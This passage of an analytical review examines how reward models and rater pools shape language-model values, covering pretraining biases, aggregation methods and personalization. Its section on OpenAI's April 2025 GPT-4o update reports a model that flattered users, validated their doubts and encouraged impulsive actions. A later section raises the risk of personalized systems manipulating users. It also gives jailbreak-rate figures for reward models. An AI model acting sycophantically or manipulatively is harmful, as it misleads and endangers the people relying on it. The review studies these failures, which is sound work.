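A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and some of its values may come from that training. This is the main alternative to explanations based on raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The study gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. In two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

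A more systematic test used 54 prompts and a list of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, such as "success") or communion (relationships, such as "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma group included five about communion and none about agency, while those for the Llama group included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction training.

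The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. They used the same labels and settings for both, so the raters couldn't explain any difference between the two. The gap in how the models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start of training, narrowed for about the first third of the run, and then stayed roughly constant. Training on more data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. Replacing one preference dataset with another made little difference.

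The paper's conclusion that preference training can't readily overcome values from pretraining is a little stronger than the results support, because training on enough comparisons largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair of reward models had a large gap after more than 630,000, although their training method deliberately preserved some of the starting model's abilities. The new reward models were also fine-tuned by training only a small number of added weights, and adjusting every weight might have removed more of the gap.

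Pretraining probably has an especially strong influence on how a reward model scores one-word answers to "the greatest thing ever", because few raters ever judge anything like them and the labels therefore provide little information. Labels probably have more influence on features raters encounter constantly, such as answer length.

Results for individual models in *Rejected Dialects* also suggest that both sources matter. Two of its reward models share a starting model, and two others share their preference data.

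| Reward model | Starting model | Preference data | Change in accuracy on AAL | Preference for mainstream English, human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Llama 3 8B | Ten datasets | −2 points | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias | Llama 3 8B | The same ten and one more | −5 points | 0.25 |
| RM-Mistral | Mistral 7B | One mixture | −2 points | 0.08 |
| Gemma baseline | Gemma 2B | The same mixture | −2 points | −0.17 |

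The two Llama models differ in accuracy although they share a starting model, and the last two differ in their preference although they learned from the same labels. Other details of training may also have differed, so this is only suggestive. A cleaner test would pair each of several starting models with each of several rater pools, using the same prompts and candidate answers. Ali and colleagues came close to this design when they trained seven models on different groups' ratings, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than broader values.

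### Models that never learned from the raters

A mismatch between a model and a group of raters is weak evidence of how that group's labels affect models if the model never trained on them. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four ready-made models from the Llama and Qwen families with people who had labelled online comments for offensiveness, hate speech, violence or acceptability. They used these people's labels only for comparison, not to train the models.

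The researchers calculated how unexpected each label was given the model's own probabilities. They summarised each person by the quartiles of these values, and each model by the quartiles for its "ghost predictions", labels the model predicted but no person chose. Larger models were more confident in these predictions than smaller ones. The researchers then checked which people's summaries were closest to the model's. If a group were no closer to the model than anyone else, about 25% of its members would be among the quarter of people closest to the model.

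With models profiled on three of the datasets, the share was about 21% to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and 28% to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Lai and colleagues hypothesize that the models share a bias from pretraining, partly because the figures were nearly identical for all four, but they did not test this.

The difference is small, and with 169 men in the sub-Saharan group, chance alone typically moves the share by about three points. The similarity between models may also be partly an artefact. A share of 21.45% appears several times, which is impossible in a group of 169 but possible in one of 676, four times as many. If the analysis pooled each person's results from all four models, that alone would make the figures similar. When the researchers profiled the models on the dataset these people had labelled, the men's share ranged from 13% to 27% depending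 on the model.

All of the demographic results also come from one dataset, so *The Ghost Annotator* is weak evidence of a demographic bias in these models, and it can't show that a rater pool caused one. Testing for a causal link would require training the models on labels from known groups, then repeating the comparison with new people from each group.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies know far more about their own training than outside auditors do, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

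OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

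A small shift in weight between two signals can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point higher than a frank one on users' approval and one point lower on the main signal. If the main signal has 55% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.1 points behind overall, and a policy that starts with even odds gives it 27% of the time at τ = 0.1. At 45%, it is 0.1 points ahead and the policy gives it 73% of the time. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

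OpenAI's checks before release relied on approval from some of the same people. In a trial with a small number of users, thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage all looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. The company released the model based on the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision. If a reward signal favours flattery because users reward it, a test based on users' approval will tend to favour flattery too.

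This is the clearest case of a company changing whose approval it rewarded and getting a different model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rater pool. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Users were also doing a different task from hired raters. They were reacting to one answer in their own conversation, often about something personal, with no guidelines and no second answer to compare it with. Hired raters might reward flattery too if they judged answers to their own problems in the same way.

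To separate these causes, OpenAI could first train the same update without the thumbs signal. It could then ask hired raters to give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in their own conversations, and ask users to compare answers under its written guidelines. If flattery increased with both kinds of feedback from users, the rater pool would be the likely cause. If it increased with thumbs ratings from either group, the cause would be the kind of feedback. OpenAI would also need to know which users press the buttons, because those who choose to give feedback may differ from those who don't.

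### Overused words

ChatGPT overuses certain words in scientific abstracts, including "delve" and "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers human feedback as one of several possible causes. If raters tended to rate answers with these words higher, training would make the words more common. The choice of algorithm and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, could also contribute. According to the paper, working out how much each possible cause is responsible is "not straightforward".

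Raters could make such a word much more common through a preference too slight for them to notice. Suppose "delve" appears in 1% of the starting model's abstracts, and raters choose an abstract with the word over an otherwise equal one 52% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the trained policy would use it in 2.2% of abstracts. If raters chose it 55% of the time, the figure would be 7%.

The claim that the raters' own English explains their preference needs separate evidence. People might choose an abstract with "delve" because the word is common where they live, because it sounds formal, or because longer and more polished abstracts happen to contain it. The model may also have learned the word from example answers during supervised fine-tuning, in which case raters may have no preference for it. Existing information about past rater pools doesn't settle the question. For example, OpenAI's survey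 of InstructGPT's contractors covered nationality but not which words they use.

Researchers could first count how often a model uses words such as "delve" before and after preference training. An increase would suggest that this stage was responsible, but wouldn't identify which raters caused it. Researchers could then show people from several countries pairs of abstracts that differ only in whether they use "delve" or a plainer word. This would take many judgements, because even with about 5,000 comparisons from each of two pools, a two-percentage-point difference between them is only twice what chance typically produces. Finally, they could train copies of the same model, each on a different country's labels, and compare how often the copies use the word.

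## Methods that do not average the raters

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep minority preferences from being lost in an average. The mildest change only whose judgements are averaged, and the most radical give each person a separate reward. Methods that depart further from a single average usually require the developer to know more about the raters, and eventually about the users as well.

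### Recruiting and reweighting

A developer can name the population that the model should serve and make the rater pool resemble it. Conitzer and colleagues would start from everyone the system will affect, including small children and others who need someone to represent them. They suggest choosing raters with the methods used to select members of citizens' assemblies, or with stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of the population. People could also elect the raters, or delegate their say to someone they trust.

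If the pool already exists, the developer can weight each group's labels by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In the earlier screening example, 30% of applicants held a minority view on a contested subject, but only 10% of the people hired did. Weighting labels from the minority-view raters by 3 and everyone else's by 0.78 reduces the reward gap on a contested pair from 1.06 to 0.49, the gap that the unscreened applicants would have produced.

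Reweighting reduces precision. With these weights, 1,000 labels are about as informative as 690 equally weighted ones. If the minority had supplied only 1% of the labels, each of theirs would need a weight of 30, and the 1,000 labels would be only about as informative as 105 equally weighted ones. The minority's ten labels would carry 30% of the total weight, so one careless rater could change the result.

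The method also assumes that the people in the pool are typical of those missing from it. This is doubtful when raters were screened with an agreement test, since the dissenters who passed may be the ones who disagreed least.

Conitzer and colleagues propose a more ambitious version, in which a model learns to predict a person's ratings from their characteristics. The developer then simulates ratings for a representative population and combines them by a chosen rule. This works only if the characteristics predict ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education made almost no difference to predictions for raters their model had not seen, so a developer would probably need to ask raters about their values too.

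Even a perfectly representative pool produces one score, so a group making up 30% of the population will lose to a united 70% on every pair where they disagree.

### Training on the spread of labels

With several labels for a pair, a developer can train on the share of raters who chose each answer instead of on the winner. If a share p chose answer a, the loss becomes

loss = −[p × log sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) + (1 − p) × log sigmoid(r(b) − r(a))].

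This is the average of the losses for the individual labels, so a developer who keeps every label as a separate record gets the same scores. Ali and colleagues included that option in their comparison of ways to combine toxicity ratings.

The main drawback is that with five raters per pair, the same budget covers only a fifth as many pairs. The benefit is limited because the reward model still outputs one number per answer, and a gap of zero between two answers' scores can mean either that raters are indifferent or that they are deeply divided. To represent division, a reward model needs to output more than one number per answer.

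### A distribution of scores for each answer

*Distributional Preference Learning* gives each answer a range of possible scores. In the simpler of its two versions, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a normal distribution. The predicted chance that a rater prefers a to b is the chance that a random draw from a's distribution exceeds one from b's:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)).

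Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 much as the sigmoid does. The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the answer the rater chose. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer a. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%. The other version, called categorical, replaces each answer's normal distribution with a probability for each of a set of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

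Estimating how wide each answer's distribution is requires comparisons with other answers, because many combinations of means and widths predict the same split on a single pair. Suppose an answer with a mean of 0 is compared with a weaker one that has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the first answer's standard deviation is also 0.5, raters should prefer it 99.8% of the time. If it is 3, they should prefer it only 74% of the time, and they should also prefer it to a stronger answer more often than its mean alone suggests. The width doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates, because it represents hidden context rather than a shortage of labels.

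The method also yields a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the means + average variance within an answer).

A value of 1 means that the text of the answer explains all the variation in scores. The paper tested this on Anthropic's 2022 preference data. In half of these comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. With the simpler version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The reward model had no information about which criterion the raters had used.

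The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same datasets. Mixing the questions lowers r² in both versions, but their values differ so much that neither can be read as the true share of variation due to hidden context. A developer would need a comparison dataset to tell whether 0.53 is low.

### The cautious reading

Once an answer has a distribution of scores, a developer can choose which point of it to use as the reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* tried the first percentile, the score an answer would exceed 99% of the time. This cautious choice penalises answers that score very badly under some of the hidden contexts.

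The test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons shows how much the reward model's caution reduced its ability to judge helpfulness.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
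|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, read at the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, read cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, read at the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, read cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With cautious scoring, the best distributional model preferred harmful answers 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring. When answers were scored by the mean, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did.

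These figures describe reward models' choices between prepared answers, and the experiment did not train a language model on the rewards. The hidden context was unusually clear-cut, since raters were answering one of two different questions. A developer that has recorded which question each rater answered can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them. The paper recommends its method for cases where nobody recorded the difference, such as when raters interpret the same instructions differently. It does not test the method on groups with different values.

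Caution could hurt a minority in such a case. In the college-aid example, the answer with the grant information has a mean utility of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4, because a fifth of students value it at 10 and the rest at 0. The answer without it has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the simpler version learned these values exactly, the first percentiles would be −7.3 and −0.1, and the cautious reading would leave the information out. This happens because the normal curve is symmetric, so one group's high values also extend it toward low values that no student holds. The categorical version would avoid this mistake, but both of its first percentiles would be 0, so the cautious reading would not favor either answer.

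More modestly, the paper suggests that developers find and read answers with wide distributions. They can do this without deciding whose preferences should take priority, and it could reveal a problem like the missing grant information before release.

### One reward model per group

The MaxMin method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose makes that decision explicitly, in favour of whichever group is worst off. It begins by sorting raters into a chosen number of groups, without using demographics:

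1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the raters assigned to it.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Policy training then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the policy to raise that average. The KL penalty still applies.

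The table adds MaxMin to the earlier tests in which GPT-4 simulated the users. The win rates are for the trained policies against the starting model, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Method | Win rate for the first group | Win rate for the second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57% | 57% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, second group outnumbered 10:1 | 55% | 45% |

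MaxMin did 12 points better for the second group than a single reward model trained on a 10:1 pool. But the paper describes the pool used to sort users for MaxMin as evenly divided, so the single reward model trained on equal groups seems to be the fairer comparison. MaxMin's advantage over that model is about four points, which is modest for a test with 50 prompts.

Sorting real raters would also take many more labels. Suppose one group picks a certain kind of answer 55% of the time and the other picks it 45% of the time. PRISM's typical participant supplied 19 comparisons. With that many from each rater, even a developer who knew both rates exactly would put only 67% of raters in the right group. Getting 90% right would take about 165 comparisons per rater.

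The rule also depends on knowing which group is worst off, and Shirali and colleagues' result implies that comparisons don't settle this. Suppose answer X scores 3 for group one and 0 for group two, while answer Y scores 1 for both. Y is better under the rule because its lowest score is higher. Subtracting 3 from all of group one's scores changes none of that group's predicted choices, but now X scores 0 for both groups and Y scores −2 for group one, so X is better. The developer has to fix the two groups' scales by some other means, and which answer is better can depend on the method chosen.

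MaxMin also ignores group size. Suppose the majority values A at 0.9 and B at 0.1, while the minority values A at 0 and B at 0.8. Without the KL penalty, the rule produces A 44% of the time, which gives both groups an average utility of 0.45. The result is the same whether the minority is 10% or 0.1% of users. An egalitarian rule is meant to work this way, but it gives a tiny group with a harmful preference as much influence as a large group with a real need, unless the developer decides which groups to count.

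### What happens as the minority shrinks

In principle MaxMin protects a small group, but the developer has to learn the group's preferences from very few labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of 1% to 20%. The smaller the minority, the less the MaxMin model's reviews suited it. MaxMin treated the two groups roughly equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

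In MaxMin, each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels. A fitted model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so the model for a group that supplies 1% of the labels has about ten times the error of a model trained on the whole dataset. MaxMin may then optimize for a preference that the group doesn't have.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning part of the reward model from all raters' labels. A shared layer identifies a small number of features that matter to raters in general, and each group has its own weights for them, so a minority's labels only have to determine a few weights. In the tests, programs simulated the raters. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained policies' answers. A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards would score 0.81 for film reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

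| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The shared layer helped most when the minority was small. On the mathematics task, MaxMin was better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because there were then enough labels and the shared layer had become a restriction. MaxMin also did better on that task with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, so some of the differences probably reflect variation between training runs.

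The tests favour sharing because the simulated groups had some preferences in common. Both groups liked short film reviews, and the minority also wanted positive ones. In mathematics, both gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. If a minority wants something that nobody else cares about, other people's labels provide little information about that preference, and the developer has to recruit more members of the minority to learn it.

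### Sets of rewards that reproduce the split

A developer who wants to represent disagreement among raters without favouring the worst off can use pairwise calibrated rewards, a 2025 method described in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026). The method trains a set of reward models so that, for each pair of answers, the share of models that prefer one answer matches the share of raters who do. It doesn't require raters' identities or predefined groups.

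A collection of reward models can represent preferences that a single model can't. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, a single model predicts an even split on every pair. Three models, one for each ranking, exactly reproduce the two-to-one splits in the pool.

But matching the splits doesn't guarantee that the models match real people. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The splits would be the same if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though B would then be the favourite of half the raters instead of none. A collection trained on the first pool could therefore match all its splits with tastes that none of those raters has. Five equally weighted models can also only represent shares in steps of 20 points, so a 10% minority would be represented as either 0% or 20%.

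The developer still has to turn the collection of models into answers. One option is to use a randomly chosen model for each response, so that each view appears in proportion to its support. Conitzer and colleagues see an argument for random variation on controversial questions, because any fixed answer leaves out some considerations. They also suggest voting rules that choose several winners, which the system could present as a short list of typical answers. A list serves everyone but makes the response longer, and it suits a question about abortion better than a request for a birthday poem.

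Population-proportional alignment, which Brodkey and colleagues also describe, looks for one shared lottery (a set of probabilities for the possible answers) that represents groups with different favourites in proportion to their share of the population. It also tries to limit what people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Proportionality is hard to achieve from anonymous comparisons, as the example with two pools shows. The splits are identical, but a proportional lottery would give A half the time in the first pool and never in the second. Such comparisons can at best narrow down how many people favour each answer.

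Even when the developer knows each group's share, a small group gains little from proportional influence, as under random dictatorship. The developer can avoid this only by giving different people different answers.

### Rewards for a group or a person

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, set out an early theory of how to learn a separate reward for each rater. Few raters supply enough labels to train a reward model alone, so the method splits the task. Everyone's labels together determine a small set of features that describe an answer, and each person's own labels determine how much that person values each feature:

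r(person, answer) = sum over features of (the person's weight × the answer's value).

Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and an answer has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth. Its reward is 2 for someone who gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0, and −1 for someone whose weights are −1 and 1. A new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate two weights here, though a realistic model would have more. Mukherjee and colleagues later applied much the same idea to groups.

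When even that is too much to ask of each person, Park and colleagues sort people into clusters and learn one reward model per cluster. Using more clusters fits each person's tastes more closely but leaves less data for each model. They prove how many comparisons are enough, assuming, among other things, that people's weights vary in every direction. A pool of similar people would fail this condition because its labels could not show how much anyone values a feature on which its members all agree.

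Brodkey and colleagues introduce groupwise learning from human feedback, which conditions on groups that can overlap. A user might be a woman, a parent and a coffee expert. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, most with hardly any data. Their method instead keeps one lottery, a probability distribution over answers, for each group and gives each user a weighted mix of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. After a user compares two answers, each of those lotteries shifts probability towards the winner. A lottery also gains weight in future mixes if it favoured the winner over the loser more than the current mix did.

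They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, using six overlapping groups, including one of everyone and others defined by age, expertise and having children. They simulated one comparison for each person in the training data from that person's ratings, and used the ratings of people held out of training to estimate how satisfied each group would be. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 kinds of people. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group, where 1 means that the group does as well as it would with the single lottery that is best for it.

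| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Groupwise learning gave the worst-served group of coffee drinkers about 93% of the satisfaction it would get from its best lottery, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The second row shows that most of this gain comes from using the groups rather than from the algorithm.

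The last row shows that serving the coffees at random was almost as good for the worst-served group as groupwise learning, and better than either of the two methods that learned from everyone together. Those two methods raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random coffee did. Random choice did badly on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

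The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed in a reserved part of the data, so the gain would probably be smaller for arbitrary groups. The experiment also did not train a language model. It used about 3,000 comparisons to choose among four fixed options, whereas a chatbot has to respond to prompts that nobody has rated. Small groups remain a problem, because reaching the same error for a group that makes up 1% of users takes ten times as many comparisons in total as for one that makes up 10%.

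### The case for personal preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that an averaged reward optimises for a user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Someone with minority preferences on formality, length and style gets a model that matches none of them. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses.

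That is true only if the system knows what each person wants. A model that is always direct pleases only the 60% who prefer directness. Suppose a personalised model guesses correctly for 70% of the people on each side. It pleases 70% of people overall, but 30% of the majority now get caveats they don't want. Letting users correct the model would reduce these errors.

Evidence on how much people benefit from personalisation is mixed. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. But when PRISM's participants returned to talk to personalised models, individual adjustment improved only marginally on pooled training. A benchmark can measure how well a model predicts or imitates a person without measuring whether that person is more satisfied with its answers.

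Most of the paper's other claims concern fairness. Gârbacea answers the objection that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of users by arguing that an overall satisfaction rate hides the people a model serves badly, and that satisfied users have nothing to compare the model with. The first argument is consistent with the simulated pools in which a reward model's overall accuracy stayed the same while its accuracy for the minority collapsed, but neither shows how many real users are served badly.

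### Privacy, echo chambers and harmful preferences

Personalisation requires a profile of each user. Gârbacea accepts that such a profile could reveal political views, health conditions or sexual orientation even if the user never mentions them, because a system can infer these from ordinary preferences. The methods differ in how much information they need about people. Distributional preference learning needs no information about who anyone is. MaxMin needs a record of which labels came from the same rater, but no information about the people who later use the model. Groupwise learning needs each user's group memberships in both training and use, and individual rewards need a history for each user.

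A system that learns what a person likes to hear may end up telling them only that. OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that rewarding users' approval can make a model sycophantic, and training on one person's preferences would target that person's approval even more precisely. Gârbacea adds that a detailed profile would help a system manipulate someone, or gradually shift their preferences towards whatever suits the system's owner. The proposed remedy is to limit personalisation and require some exposure to other views, partly on the grounds that many people would rather not be in an echo chamber.

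Gârbacea also argues that shared models have the opposite fault, citing research in which extensive use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a reason to worry about uniformity, but averaging raters may not be the cause, since a company might train its model to be neutral on purpose.

The paper's answer to harmful preferences is "bounded personalization", which divides behaviour into three categories.

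| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise freely | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden subjects, sensitive content, vulnerable users |
| Keep the same for everyone | Facts, safety-critical information, content that harms other people |

The principle is that people may decide what mainly affects themselves, but not what affects others. This works well for the raters who disagreed about the length of an answer on necklaces, but less well for the request about physically disciplining a pet. The pet is a third party, so the answer seems to belong in the last category, but people disagree about what counts as harm to a pet. Somebody has to choose one rule for everyone, which brings back the problem of combining different people's judgements.

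### Settling shared behaviour by collective choice

Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through public deliberation that people can contest. Conitzer and colleagues see the same need and argue that developers should openly choose the rule for combining judgements instead of inheriting one from a loss function. In one of their proposals, each member of a jury ranks the answers to each prompt, an explicit voting rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the combined ranking. They expect the result to be fairer, less likely to miss something important, and easier to accept.

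The choice of rule matters. Their paper gives an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count puts C first. Instant run-off eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs elects B, because the majorities form a cycle and the rule breaks it by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B. The winner depends on the rule, so an open procedure can't remove the value judgement from alignment, though it does let people see who made that judgement and object.

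Some rules also give raters less to gain by misreporting. Suppose three raters score an answer 3, 6 and 6, and the first wants the collective score as close to 3 as possible. If the developer takes the mean, the first rater can lower the result from 5 to 4 by claiming 0. The same claim leaves the median at 6. Park and colleagues propose having raters divide 100% among the candidate answers and charging them an amount calculated to make honesty their best strategy. Running such a scheme with thousands of paid raters would be complicated, and using a jury for every prompt multiplies the cost of labelling by the size of the jury.

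Conitzer and colleagues allow for more than one model. They compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, where people with very different tastes may do better to split up. Countries could train their own models, or developers could collect judgements first and then use them to group people. But splitting up can divide people needlessly, and it is impossible when an institution such as the US federal government needs one system for everybody. The separate systems could also come into conflict with each other.

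Personalisation is most convincing for style, where one person's choice doesn't affect others, and collective choice is most convincing where the model's behaviour affects people outside the conversation. The two positions differ mainly on cases in between, such as religious or political advice. Gârbacea would let a model adapt to the user in these cases, under safeguards, while a public process might decide that the model should present the same range of views to everyone.

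### Methods in use

The only form of personalisation in this group that is clearly in wide use works through the prompt. Brodkey and colleagues point to ChatGPT's custom instructions (2023) and memory (2024), which let a model use what a user has told it. These features don't require a reward model that takes the rater's identity into account, and a reward model trained on pooled labels may still have shaped how the model responds to the instructions.

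Developers have also made some use of public input. Conitzer and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, as an example of people collectively choosing an AI system's principles. People can choose the written principles this way, but an AI judge still has to apply them to individual answers.

The published tests of distributional preference learning, MaxMin, the shared layer and groupwise learning all use research models, simulated raters or ratings of a few fixed options. None describes the training of a commercial model. Companies disclose little about their preference data, so some may use these methods without saying so, but outsiders have no good reason to assume that a released model was trained on anything other than pooled judgements.
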